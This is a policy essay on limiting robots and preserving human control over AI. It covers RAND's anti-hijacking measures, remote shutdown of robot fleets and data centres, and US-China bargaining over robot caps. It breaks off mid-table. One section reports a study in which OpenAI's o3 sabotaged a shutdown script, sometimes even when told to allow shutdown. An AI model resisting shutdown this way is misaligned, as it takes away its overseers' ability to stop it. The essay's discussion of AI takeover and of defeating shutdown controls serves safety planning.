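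China's first six national humanoid robot standards, which take effect on April 1, 2027, mostly set minimum abilities. According to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a robot should grasp rigid objects successfully at least 90% of the time, and the recommended top speed near people is half a meter a second. Such standards make robots safer to be near and more suitable for work.

### RAND's pyramid

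*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), from the think tank RAND, contains the fullest plan for regulating robots against hijacking. It warns that a single software update could put millions of robots under an enemy's control. A lone criminal might use a hijacked robot to stalk or assault someone, and an organized group might use many of them for terror. In the worst cases, a hostile state or an AI with its own goals would turn robots across a country against the country's infrastructure. The paper adds that if robots had already taken over repair work, there might be too few trained people left to restore services.

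The researchers arrange the remedies in a pyramid. The base is safe design, so that a malfunctioning robot goes somewhere harmless and waits. The middle layer is security against tampering and hacking. The top layer is liability, mandatory standards and, for the most dangerous uses, bans. One possible ban would cover making, assembling and delivering hazardous materials with no people involved at any stage. This is the closest the paper comes to a rule against lights-out factories.

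They also give examples of specific rules. The first two columns of the table summarize the main ones, and the third gives a weakness of each.

| Rule | Purpose | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No general AI in robot controllers | Limits a robot to navigation and its assigned task | A general AI may still design the narrower controller |
| Human approval before a general AI writes or downloads a controller | Stops AI from reprogramming robots alone | Busy reviewers may approve without reading |
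| Wireless reception only from authorized sources | Prevents hijacking during work | Pushes computing into the robot's body |
| Software updates only by wire, at authorized charging stations | Blocks remote tampering | Robots charge often, so a bad update still spreads |
| Encrypted link for authorized people | Lets them steer a faulty robot away from danger | Stolen credentials give the same control |
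| Receivers for keep-away and safe-shutdown signals | Keeps robots away from sensitive places and stops them safely | False signals could halt healthy robots |
| Limits on speed, reach and force | Reduces injuries | Makes some robots less useful |

The wireless rule conflicts with another concern raised in the paper. Vermeer and colleagues consider robots most dangerous when they combine mobility, dexterity and enough onboard computing to run a general AI. If a robot can't receive instructions from a data center, its owner has a strong reason to put more computing on board.

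If robots receive updates by wire while charging, and every robot charges once a day, a malicious update could still reach the whole fleet within a day of entering the charging stations. Requiring manufacturers to send each update to 1% of robots and wait a week before updating the rest would give people a better chance of noticing a malicious one, though urgent security fixes would need an exception.

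The paper's general advice is to prefer specialized robots with only the features their jobs require, because a hijacked robot vacuum can do far less harm than a hijacked humanoid. This is sound advice against hijacking, but it does little to preserve leverage, because even a machine as specialized as Microsoft's fiber-cleaning prototype can replace technicians. Specialization still helps a little, since a self-sufficient AI population would need many more kinds of machine, each with its own spare parts.

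Vermeer and colleagues are pessimistic about broad bans. People would have to agree that a ban was worthwhile, inspectors would have to check huge numbers of machines, and companies could design robots that complied with the wording of the law but defeated its purpose. They conclude that most if not all comprehensive restrictions on combinations of abilities would harm economic competitiveness. They therefore favor rules that depend on the setting, so that a vacuum robot would be allowed in an office but not in a military command center. However, they support a complete civilian ban on armed, generally capable robots, and they want the government to set up institutions to manage all this before robots become common.

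### One robot, a fleet, a data center

An emergency stop button is designed for a person standing next to one dangerous machine. Someone who needed 30 seconds to reach each robot would take more than four hours to stop 500 of them, even if none of them moved away. Stopping a fleet spread over thousands of buildings requires a remote signal.

Robots with a remote shutdown control can either run until they receive a stop command or run only while they keep receiving permission. A hijacker can defeat the first design by blocking the command, but under the second, blocking the signal makes the robots stop. If each permission lasts 24 hours and renewals are spread evenly over the day, half the fleet halts within 12 hours of the authorities ending renewals, and all of it within 24. Permissions that last an hour would stop the fleet much faster, but any outage longer than an hour would also halt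 the robots carrying medicine around a hospital. Hospital robots could reasonably have longer permissions than robots in a robot factory.

Stopping a data center mostly means cutting its electricity. Many American computer rooms have an emergency button near the exit that disconnects the servers, their batteries and the cooling, mainly to protect firefighters. The national electrical code requires the button only if the designer uses certain relaxed wiring rules, and owners often leave it out because people press it by accident.

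Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires large new electricity users, including data centers of 75 MW or more, to install equipment so they can be disconnected from the grid when power runs short. The law was written to prevent blackouts, not to stop AI systems, and a disconnected data center can keep computing on its own generators. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, came closer to an AI shutdown law. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut down every copy under their control, and operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off a customer.

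Cutting the power at one site also doesn't stop a model that is running at others. People would need to know every site that held a copy and have someone at each, including any abroad, with the authority and willingness to shut it down. At the costs assumed earlier for Hyperion, an idle 2 GW site loses about $2.3 million an hour, or $55 million a day. A manager who isn't sure whether an alarm is real therefore has a strong reason to wait, so a law should specify who decides and protect that person if the alarm turns out to be false.

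### Keeping the switch separate

A switch is useful only if whatever has gone wrong with the machine hasn't also disabled the switch. Let β be the chance that it has, and let q be the chance that the switch fails for some unrelated reason. The chance that the machine can't be stopped is then

F = β + (1 − β)q.

If q is one in a thousand and the switch shares nothing with the machine, F is 0.1%. If β is 10%, F rises to about 10%, and making the switch a hundred times more reliable barely lowers it. Spending money on separating the switch from the machine therefore reduces F much more than spending it on a better switch.

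Against a deliberate opponent, β can be close to 1. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of math problems on a computer with a script that would shut it down partway through. The model sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the researchers told it to allow the shutdown. It could do this because the script was a file on the computer it was using. People have also attacked shutdown controls. In 2017 intruders got into the safety controllers that shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant if its main controls fail. Engineers found out only because an error in the intruders' software shut the plant down.

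A separate switch needs its own power, wiring and sensors, and it shouldn't rely on the machine's own report that it has stopped. Such a switch is difficult to combine with a gentle shutdown. Vermeer and colleagues want a failing robot to avoid people first, then critical infrastructure, and then to move to a safe place, all of which requires working software. Cutting the power requires no software, but it would make a flying drone fall. Factory machines often use a compromise that would suit many robots. The control system gets a few seconds to stop the machine safely, and then a separate timer cuts the power whether or not the machine has stopped.

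### Who else might use it

Anyone who controls a system that can stop a million robots can threaten to use it. A national shutdown system would therefore attract the hijackers that Vermeer and colleagues worry about, from extortionists to hostile states. An AI system could also use it against rivals or the robots guarding a site.

The rightful owner of a shutdown switch might also misuse it. In 2022, Russian soldiers stole farm machines from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, and few people objected when the dealer locked the machines from hundreds of miles away. The next year, Polish hackers hired to fix broken trains reported finding code that disabled trains that had spent time in a competitor's workshop. The manufacturer, Newag, denied putting it there. A robot maker with a similar lock could decide who may repair its robots, which would leave independent mechanics with less leverage.

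The safest arrangement is probably to require more authorization for larger shutdowns. Anyone nearby should be able to stop one robot, and a licensed operator should be able to shut down one block of a data center. Stopping every robot in a country should take several officials in different institutions, each holding part of the key. That would slow the response to a real emergency by minutes or hours, which is a reasonable delay unless the robots are already attacking people.

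### What robot makers want

Robot makers mostly accept safety standards and want to help write them. Agility Robotics, which makes the warehouse humanoid Digit, warns in its *Industrial Humanoid Policy* against "arbitrary regulations that stifle creativity", but accepts that companies have an immense responsibility to the people their technology affects. Its chief executive, Peggy Johnson, wants American policymakers to rely on voluntary, industry-led standards rather than binding rules, Le Fil Robotique reports. In China, the manufacturers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the mandatory ethics standard, according to Stan.

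Robot manufacturers have useful knowledge, especially about how to stop a robot without it falling on someone. They also have a commercial interest in preventing injuries, which would scare off customers, but not in keeping AI dependent on people, because a robot that needs fewer human repairs is a better product. They will therefore probably accept mandatory stop controls, which add a modest cost to each robot, much more readily than a cap on sales or a rule that reserves repairs for people.

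## China's robot drive and the limits of acting alone

A robot cap or a staffing rule binds only the country that adopts it, and most new factory robots now go to China. Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That was 59% of the world total and about nine times the almost 38,500 installed in the United States. China already had 2,027,000 robots in use in 2024, according to the federation's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025), or about 43% of the 4,664,000 that China Daily reported worldwide.

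Chinese brands supplied 195,000 of the robots installed in 2025. Foreign brands supplied the rest, and their installations grew almost twice as fast, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The boom still relies partly on Japanese and European designs, although several of the companies behind them build robots in China.

### How many humanoids

Humanoids are a much smaller business, and shipment counts vary widely. In August 2026 Zhang Feng, who heads a national industry group, put China's shipments for the first half of the year at more than 40,000, or 97% of the world total. His group did not disclose how it counted (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports lower figures for the same six months: Counterpoint Research found a little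 over 22,000 worldwide, Smart Analytics Global found 19,100, and another Chinese alliance claimed more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone.

Part of the gap may come from loose wording. In *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*, 高 (2026) reports that Wei Wei of China's industry ministry said output had passed 40,000 by the end of June. Wei gave no starting date, so he may have meant every humanoid China had ever made. Subtracting the 14,400 or so shipped in 2025 would leave about 26,000, close to Counterpoint's figure. This reading is still a guess, because Zhang's statement doesn't fit it.

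The ministry expects China to make more than 100,000 humanoid robots in 2026. Xinhua reported the forecast in July in *China's output of humanoid robot to exceed 100,000 this year* (2026), and Wei repeated it in October. That output would be about six times the world's total in 2025, well above the fourfold growth that Plan A would allow for robots as a whole. But if 26,000 is right for the first half, manufacturers would have to make nearly three times as many in the second half to reach the forecast.

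Company accounts are more dependable, but their totals also vary with when a robot is counted. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215. A treaty would have to specify whether a robot counts when a company finishes, ships or sells it.

### Plans, money and warnings

China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 makes robotics central to industry and steers AI research toward physical uses, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Earlier plans set more specific targets. A 2023 plan aimed to double the number of robots per factory worker between 2020 and 2025, and that year the industry ministry called for mass production of humanoids by 2025.

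In March 2025 China's central government announced a state venture fund meant to attract about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over twenty years for robotics, AI and other new technologies. Several cities have their own robot funds. A Reuters review of public tenders found that government purchases of humanoids and related technology rose from 4.7 million yuan in 2023 to 214 million in 2024. Some humanoids go to centers where people guide them through tasks to produce training data. The ministry has also arranged trials in more than 300 settings, including warehouses, restaurants and homes.

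This makes output a poor guide to how much work the robots do. A humanoid in a training center doesn't replace any workers, though the data it produces may make later humanoids useful.

Officials also worry about waste. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, has warned companies and local governments at least three times since August 2025 not to rush into fashionable industries. A Beijing commentary, Qianlong's *“防止盲目跟风”，听懂国家发改委的屡屡提醒* (2026), complains that some places built robot parks before they had any robot industry, and that many prefer final assembly to the harder core technology. It compares this to the overbuilding of electric cars, batteries and solar panels. According to Gasgoo's *116,000 New Enterprises Added in First Half, Humanoid Robots Move Towards 100,000-Unit* (2026), 116,000 new companies registered in the humanoid sector in the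 first half of 2026, though very few of them can be making humanoids.

The NDRC is still promoting the robot industry while warning about it. At the August 2026 press conference where it gave its latest warning, it also promised better training data and more places to test robots, according to Global Times' *China requires robotics industry development to suit local conditions* (2026). Yicai's *国家发改委谈机器人产业* (2026) reports that the agency also plans to help companies move from prototypes to mass production. It wants companies to make more robots that work instead of copying the same machine. Even a crash might not reduce the number of robots for long, because overbuilding could make them cheap, as it did with solar panels.

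### Factories in the dark

China's best-known lights-out factory is Xiaomi's phone plant in Beijing's Changping district, which the company presented in July 2024. According to press reports, it runs around the clock, makes a phone every second and can make 10 million a year. A phone every second would come to more than 31 million a year, so either the plant runs about a third of the time or the rate is a peak.

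The unattended work is mostly assembly and testing, with software that looks for faults and adjusts the equipment. The parts come from elsewhere. The first phones Xiaomi advertised from the plant had Qualcomm processors that TSMC made in Taiwan, and other suppliers provided the screens and cameras. Detecting a fault with software is much easier than replacing a worn gripper, which technicians still do.

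Publicity about an earlier Chinese plant was more misleading. In 2015 People's Daily reported that Changying Precision, a maker of phone parts in Dongguan, had cut the staff of one factory from 650 to 60 by installing robots. Headlines called the factory unmanned, although three people watched each production line and others ran the control system. Monthly output per worker reportedly rose from 8,000 pieces to 21,000. But with so few workers left, total monthly output would have fallen by about three-quarters, from 5.2 million pieces to 1.26 million, unless the figures describe different things.

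The factory that looks most like the start of an industrial explosion is in Japan, where FANUC, one of the largest makers of industrial robots, has used robots to build robots near Mount Fuji since 2001. A 2003 magazine article reported that the robots built about 50 more a day and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days, with the heating and air conditioning off. According to another widely repeated account, four workers staff each shift. Either way, people supply the materials, repair the machines and take the finished robots away, and FANUC buys precision gears from companies such as Nabtesco.

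The plant would probably not need a permit, because thirty days is only a third of the ninety-day threshold. Robots have built robots there for 25 years without runaway growth, because the plant automates only the last steps of a long production chain.

### America's answer

The United States is trying to keep foreign robots out and build more of its own. Most electronic devices need approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can sell them in the country. On July 28, 2026, the agency stopped approving new foreign-made "advanced robotic devices", which include mobile robots such as humanoids and four-legged machines. The FCC (2026) acted because security agencies had found that foreign powers could use such robots to watch Americans or take control of the machines remotely.

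The FCC's ban applies to robots from every foreign country, but it has large gaps. According to the FCC's fact sheet, shops can still sell models the agency approved earlier, owners can keep their robots, and the rule doesn't affect federal purchases. The Department of War can exempt specific products. Industrial arms, stationary robots and machines under 4.4 pounds are also exempt, according to humanoid.guide's *FCC humanoid robot ban blocks future foreign made models*.

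In July the House also passed a bill to stop the military from using Chinese robots (Chen, *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*, 2026). A congressional subcommittee took up the GUARD Act, meant to keep Chinese humanoids and robot dogs out of critical infrastructure (IANS, *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security*, 2026).

Factory equipment is a harder case because America needs the imports. *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the country buys most of its factory robots abroad. *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?* (Sun, 2026) calculates that imports make up about half of the $11.4 billion American market for machine tools. On October 28, after an investigation found that imports of robots and industrial machinery threatened national security, President Trump issued the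 proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (The White House, 2026). It set no tariffs and gave officials 180 days to negotiate with trading partners. Sun found no American company confirmed to make grinders for small gears in volume, so a tariff on those grinders could slow the American robot makers it was meant to help.

None of this is meant to preserve human leverage. The administration presented the July bans as protecting the American AI buildout, according to Reuters' *Trump administration bans Chinese humanoid robots* (2026). Brendan Schulman of the American robot maker Boston Dynamics saw the October decision as a strong sign that the government would support a domestic supply chain, according to Yam News' *美國評估進口機器人威脅國安 川普暫不課關稅尋求協商* (2026).

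Keeping out the cheapest humanoids may slow the spread of humanoids in America for a few years, but it will probably do little to slow China's progress. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026), Morningstar analyst Kangyuxiao Li said the ban would not materially slow Chinese development because China has a large manufacturing base and other export markets. He added that the ban would shield American developers from price competition.

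The FCC's procedure is more relevant to a safety policy than its purpose, because a government can stop new robot models nationwide by refusing an approval they already need, without hiring many inspectors. But the FCC can add devices to its list only when security agencies tell it to, and the current finding covers only foreign production, so a limit on American-made robots would need a new legal basis.

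### Two countries and four outcomes

A simple game shows when one country's restraint is worthwhile. In the game, the United States and China each choose whether to restrain their robots or build freely. A country that builds freely gains 10 points. A country that holds back while its rival builds loses 10 points in industry and military strength. Both countries lose 1 point for each percentage point of risk that people lose control of AI, wherever the AI comes from.

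The table shows three versions of the game, with the American score first in each cell. When risks add up, each country that builds adds 8 percentage points of risk. When one builder is enough to create the danger, the risk is 15% if one country builds and 20% if both do. When American AI is the main danger, American building adds 25 points and Chinese building adds 5. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

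| | Risks add up | One builder is enough | American AI is the main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only the US restrains | −18, 2 | −25, −5 | −15, 5 |
| Only China restrains | 2, −18 | −5, −25 | −15, −35 |
| Both build | −6, −6 | −10, −10 | −20, −20 |

When the two countries' risks add up, each country scores higher by building, whatever the other does. Both therefore build and score −6, though both would prefer the 0 they would get if neither built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If America held back alone, the risk would fall from 16% to 8%, but America would score 12 points lower than if it had built. If Chinese factories also took over the production America gave up, the risk might not fall at all.

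If one builder is enough for a disaster, neither country wants to break a deal, because defecting would move it from 0 to −5. But both countries could also get stuck building, since holding back alone is the worst outcome. Let q be the chance that the other side keeps its word. Restraint is the better choice if

−25(1 − q) > −5q − 10(1 − q),

which means that q must be above 0.75. Shared fear can hold a deal together, but only if each side is at least three-quarters sure of the other. Inspections would matter mainly because they could raise q.

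If American AI is the main danger, America does better by restraining its robots even when China doesn't, because the risk falls from 30% to 5%. A deal would leave America another 15 points better off and China only 5 points worse off. America could therefore offer China something worth between 5 and 15 points, such as access to chips, and both would gain.

This version somewhat resembles the present. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters was in the United States. Most new robots are in China, and an AI population needs both computing power and robots to become self-sufficient. If people kept doing the repairs in American data centers, most of the computing power in large clusters would still depend on human labor, even if China filled its factories with robots.

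Leakage could undo this. Let λ be the share of the American risk that moves abroad when America restrains itself. If China is building, America removes 25(1 − λ) points of risk by restraining itself but gives up 20 points, so restraint is worthwhile only if λ is below 0.2. A general limit on robots could easily leak more than that, because a company can build its robot factory in Mexico and have an American AI run it over a network. A rule about repairs in existing data centers would leak less, at least until companies chose sites for the next ones.

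The American lead in AI may not last either. ABC News noted that Chinese AI is rapidly gaining ground, and a thief could steal an American model and take it to a country with plenty of robots. Once Chinese AI is just as dangerous, American restraint alone would leave much of the risk in place, and the case for a deal would depend on fear and trust.

### Dividing 230 million robots

Plan A would give the United States 35% of the world's robots, or 80 million of roughly 230 million in 2032. The reviewer who questioned its permit price also expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because there is no obvious way to divide the total that both sides would settle on. An equal allowance per person would shrink China's lead, and Washington would object to shares based on the robots each country already has. The table shows how some possible rules would divide the same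 total.

| Basis for the shares | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 10 million | 40 million |
| Economic output at market prices | 60 million | 38 million |
| Industrial robots in use in 2024 | 19 million | 100 million |
| Industrial robots installed in 2025 | 15 million | 136 million |

Population would be a poor basis for Washington. It would reduce China's advantage only from about five to one, based on robots in use, to four to one, and would leave America with even fewer robots. Economic output is the only basis in the table that favors America, and even that would give it well under 80 million robots.

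Plan A also gives America 35% of the chips, so in effect each country would trade part of its lead for part of the other's. America's share of AI computing power would fall from about three-quarters to about a third, and its share of industrial robots would rise from 8% to about a third. That is a reasonable basis for a bargain, but each government would be strengthening its rival where the rival is now weakest.

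The shares would also depend on how a treaty defined a robot. The FCC's definition requires a device to meet several conditions, including moving around on land, according to CAICT's *FCC issues ban on foreign-made advanced robots and power inverters*. Using that definition in a treaty would leave out nearly all of China's two million industrial robots. If the treaty did count them, negotiators would have to decide how many bolted-down welding arms equal one humanoid, and each side would want a low weight for the type of robot it had most of.

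America and China may also want a cap at different times. The reviewer expects American voters to demand something like a cap before 2031, and expects China's government to face less pressure to match it. America would then be more eager for a deal than China and would probably have to make larger concessions to get one.

A complete ban on some uses would avoid the problem of setting each country's share, since every country's limit would be zero. The two governments could agree that no robot may repair the power and cooling equipment of a large data center, or service chipmaking machines, without a person doing an essential part of the work. If they left other workplaces alone, inspectors would have far fewer places to check. Beijing would still be hard to persuade, because it wants to make its own advanced chips and may see automation as a way to catch up.

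### Doubts about the deal

Agreeing on shares would not make either country keep to them. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the United States and China could face a common danger and still disagree about who gets to be stronger. Plan A offers China shared research and time for its companies to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that kept America's lead would look to Beijing like containment. He adds that Chinese leaders might fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that they control.

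Friedman also doubts the inspections. Plan A needs declarations and new monitoring equipment for about 99% of the world's AI computing power within roughly three years, and by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems don't exist. Even perfect monitoring only reveals a broken promise, and doesn't give a government a reason to keep its promise after its leaders or technology have changed.

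The United States and China would each face obstacles in carrying out the plan. An American president can't reorganize private laboratories and data centers alone, because Congress, the courts and the states all have a say, and a treaty needs Senate approval. China can direct its industries more easily but is poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure about military projects. Friedman thinks Plan A implicitly assumes that each country also has the other's strengths.

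Another critic worries about relying on each side's ability to destroy the other's computing power to hold the deal together. If China's economy depended less on chips than America's, China might gain by triggering this mutual destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China's lead in factories and robots makes this objection more serious. There is also no instrument that can show a rival's AI is getting out of control as clearly as radar shows a missile launch.

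By Friedman's account, the plan's own analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. A member of the team behind the plan replied to the critic that they had debated how many rules to write into the deal and chosen to let governments settle disputes case by case. He thought even this loose arrangement would significantly improve on the status quo, and he invited better designs. He also accepted that China would have less reason to want a deal if it caught up in AI, but said America would then have more, because the side falling behind usually gains most from a pause.

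The same logic applies to robots, though the reply doesn't mention them. America is far behind in robots, so it has more to gain from a cap on them, while China has more to gain from a limit on chips. Friedman would start with something much smaller than either, such as narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each side can reverse. A ban on repairs by robots at a few dozen declared data centers would fit. Countries would lose little by agreeing to it while robots still do the job badly, and one that suspected cheating could withdraw without having given up its factories.

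## What restraint costs aging, labor-short economies

Countries that are running short of workers would find limits on robots hardest to accept. Japan, South Korea and Germany are among them, and all three use so many robots that a limit that excluded them would miss much of the world's robot use. How much a limit would hurt them depends on how many workers they lack and how much of the missing work robots could do.

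### The missing care workers

Japan had about 2.15 million care workers in fiscal 2022. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (2024), in *第9期介護保険事業計画に基づく介護職員の必要数について*, added up regional forecasts and found that the country would need 2.72 million in fiscal 2040. The difference of 570,000, often called a shortage, is the growth in need since fiscal 2022. The actual shortage depends on how many people take the jobs. The ministry reports that the care workforce shrank by 29,000 in fiscal 2023, its first fall since Japan introduced care insurance in 2000. For health and welfare work as a whole, the ministry projects that Japan will need 10.7 million workers in 2040 and have 9.74 million.

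Low pay is part of the reason Japan is short of care workers. They earn an average of 303,000 yen a month, 83,000 yen below the general average, according to Nippon.com's *Living with the Reality of Dementia*. 鞠川阳子 argues in *日本养老照护体系的结构性断裂正在显形* (2026) that better pay can't solve the shortage, because every industry is competing for a shrinking working-age population. The Recruit Works Institute, a Japanese think tank, projects that Japan's economy will be 11 million workers short by 2040.

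A government projection reported by China Daily (2025) shows Japan with 2.81 million too few production workers in 2040 but 2.14 million too many office workers. Some of the people who could fill the production jobs will therefore be working in offices, and AI that automates office work would free more of them. A rule that slowed robots but not software would push people toward physical work, though many former clerks would not want to lift patients for a care worker's wage.

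Other countries face similar gaps. Germany's Federal Statistical Office projected in 2024 that the country would need 2.15 million nursing and care staff by 2049, up from 1.62 million in 2019, and would be 280,000 to 690,000 short. The Bank of Korea estimated the same year that South Korea's shortage of care workers would grow from 190,000 in 2022 to between 610,000 and 1.55 million in 2042. China's health authorities count about 35 million older people who can't fully look after themselves and expect about 46 million by 2035. These figures measure the need for care rather than a staff shortage, but China's working-age population is already shrinking.

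### Aging countries buy more robots

Factories in aging countries have already responded to scarce labor by automating. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Demographics and Automation* (2021) compared countries between 1993 and 2014, measuring aging by the ratio of workers over 55 to younger workers. A 10-percentage-point rise in that ratio was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of three robots per thousand over the period. Aging alone explained about 35% of the variation in robot adoption between countries. In 2014 the United States had 8.4 robots per thousand industrial workers, while Japan had 13.8, Germany 17.1 and South Korea 19.7.

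Their explanation is that young and middle-aged people do most of the manual work in factories, so when they become scarce, their wages rise and employers have more reason to buy machines that replace them. To rule out the possibility that robots had instead changed who lived and worked in a country, for example by discouraging immigration, the economists predicted each country's aging from birth rates decades earlier. The result barely changed. They found no similar effect on tools that help workers without replacing them.

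The finding covers industry and explicitly excludes services, so it doesn't show how fast nursing homes would buy robots. It does suggest that a limit would most affect countries with the oldest populations, and that pressure to relax it would grow with each smaller generation. Aging countries also develop and export more automation technology, so machines designed for Japan's labor shortage are also used in countries without a shortage.

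### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

The best evidence on care comes from a Japanese subsidy. In 2015 the central government began giving prefectures money they could use to help nursing homes buy robots, and some prefectures started sooner or paid for more robots than others. The subsidy typically covered half the price, up to about $1,000 per robot. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) used these differences as a natural experiment. They studied 857 homes in 2017, about a quarter of which had a robot. The most common robots were monitors that alerted staff when a resident fell or got out of bed. Others helped staff lift people or helped residents walk, bathe and use the toilet.

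In a simple comparison, care homes with robots had 3 to 8% more staff. Because well-run homes might be more likely to buy robots, the researchers then used only the differences in robot adoption explained by the subsidies. They estimated that robots led homes to employ 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses, with all of the increase in part-time and other flexible jobs. Managers were less likely to say that keeping staff was a problem, but the drop in turnover was too small to distinguish from chance.

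The direction of the result is more believable than its size. The average home had 42 care workers, so a 28% increase means about 12 more people, mostly in response to bed sensors and lifting aids. These homes were almost full, charged regulated prices and showed no measurable gain in revenue growth, so it is hard to see how they paid for 12 more people unless many worked short hours, which the survey did not record. Homes also recruit from the same pool of workers, so some of the added staff may have come from other homes.

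A second study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024), followed homes between surveys in early 2020 and 2022 and found much smaller effects. Homes that added robots gained staff and kept them longer, and their caregivers spent more of their time on tasks that need a human touch. Doubling a home's monitoring robots was associated with about 3% more caregivers, or 1.2 people, according to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute. Homes with more robots also physically restrained residents less often. ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024) reports that bed sores fell by 26% and falls at night by 7%, though robots that help residents move around were associated with more falls. These are correlations, and the pandemic began between the two surveys.

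Neither study found that robots let a home manage with fewer people. The robots seem to make a hard job more bearable and the care somewhat better, which is valuable but doesn't make up for a shortage of 570,000 workers.

### What general-purpose robots can do so far

Most of these devices would fall outside a limit on general-purpose robots, because a bed sensor can't move and a lifting aid does only one job. 鞠川阳子 notes that Japanese subsidies now go to lifts, powered back-support suits and sensors rather than humanoid robots.

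Humanoids have done much less. In 2025 researchers at Waseda University in Tokyo showed a 150-kilogram prototype called AIREC rolling a man onto his side, as caregivers do to change a diaper or prevent bed sores. They hoped it might be ready for care work around 2030, at a starting price of at least 10 million yen, or about $67,000. A photograph in *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040* (Udinmwen, 2026) shows a wheeled humanoid carrying trays of dishes in a trial at a Nagoya hospital in September 2026. Carrying dishes saves staff some walking, but bathing a frail person who may suddenly grab the robot's arm is much harder.

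Construction and farming show the same split. Commercial robots tie reinforcing bars, drill ceilings and milk cows, and tractors steer themselves across fields, but each does one kind of job. In 2018 a Japanese research humanoid, HRP-5P, picked up a plasterboard panel and screwed it to a wall, but it worked slowly and in a laboratory mock-up. People still do most of the work that varies from one room or plant to the next, such as plumbing an old house or picking soft fruit.

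On June 30, 2026, Japan's industry ministry, METI, announced a revised strategy that aims to put about 10 million AI robots to work by 2040. The practical use and performance of AI robots remained limited, according to The Star's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026). The first tasks listed in the Cabinet Secretariat's *AIロボティクス戦略に基づく主要政策パッケージ* include inspection, carrying, cleaning and loading pallets, none of which requires touching a patient.

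Limiting robots that don't yet work well does little economic harm today. But manufacturers learn from robots in real workplaces, so banning clumsy ones would also delay better ones.

### Agents against tools

The largest estimates of what restraint would cost come from models of the whole economy. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for RAND, compares two imagined economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI helps people work and do research but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI systems work on their own and can multiply. Output in Agent World is

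Y = K^α × [A(L + ωM)]^(1−α),

where K is machines and buildings, A is technology, L is the number of human workers, M is the number of AI agents, and ω is how many workers each agent is worth. Sytsma sets α at 0.35 and lets ω range from 1 to 10. In Tool World M is zero, so the number of people limits growth.

Over 1,000 simulations with different assumptions, Agent World grew by an average of 5.8% a year, compared with 2% for Tool World. The report's introduction says this makes Agent World "nearly four times larger by 2045". That means larger than Tool World in 2045, not today's economy, and the exact average is 3.55 times. A few simulations with explosive growth raise that average. Growing at 5.8% a year instead of 2% would make an economy only about 2.1 times as large after twenty years, and the median gap of 2.6 percentage points would make it about 1.7 times as large.

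Sytsma assumes that alignment is solved, that displaced workers cause no disruption, and that an AI agent can replace a person in any job. Sytsma chose these assumptions to estimate an upper bound on the benefits. But the model doesn't represent a robot ban, because Tool World forbids autonomous software as well as autonomous machines, and the model doesn't distinguish computer work from physical work.

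Much of the gain also comes from research, which a robot limit would affect less. In simulations, growth barely improved when agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce, but it rose sharply when they made up more than 90%. AI could do much of that research on computers, although experiments and new factories would still require physical work.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, comes closer to the right comparison by keeping physical work human while computers take over mental work. If physical work has a weight of β in production, the economy grows at

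g = (1 − β)c + β(n + a),

where c is the growth of computing power, n of the labor force and a of workers' productivity. With β at one half, computing power growing 20% a year, a labor force shrinking 1% a year and no gain in productivity, the economy still grows 9.5% a year. Physical workers also keep half of all income, so a large part of what robot owners lose goes to people who work with their hands.

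That result is too optimistic for elder care. In the formula, extra computing can make up for any shortage of physical labor, but software cannot turn a patient over in bed. National income could therefore grow quickly under a limit on robots while nursing homes stayed short of staff.

### Five years without care robots

Japan's official forecasts allow a rough estimate of how much care work would be lost to a delay. Suppose useful general-purpose care robots would otherwise spread through Japan from the mid-2030s, and a restriction postpones this by five years. Homes would adopt the robots gradually, and the delay would push back the whole process, so the total loss would be five years of the work robots would do at full use. The health ministry expects Japan to need the equivalent of 2.06 million full-time care workers in fiscal 2040, rounded here to 2 million.

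The low case is based on today's lifting aids. 鞠川阳子 reports that in a home with 50 residents, these save the equivalent of one or two full-time workers' time. At the staffing ratio Eggleston and colleagues found, such a home would have about 42 nurses and care workers, so the saving is roughly 3%. The high case assumes that robots do 30% of care work, perhaps by taking over most of the lifting, cleaning, fetching and night rounds, but the 30% figure is a guess.

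| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Share of care work done by robots | 3% | 30% |
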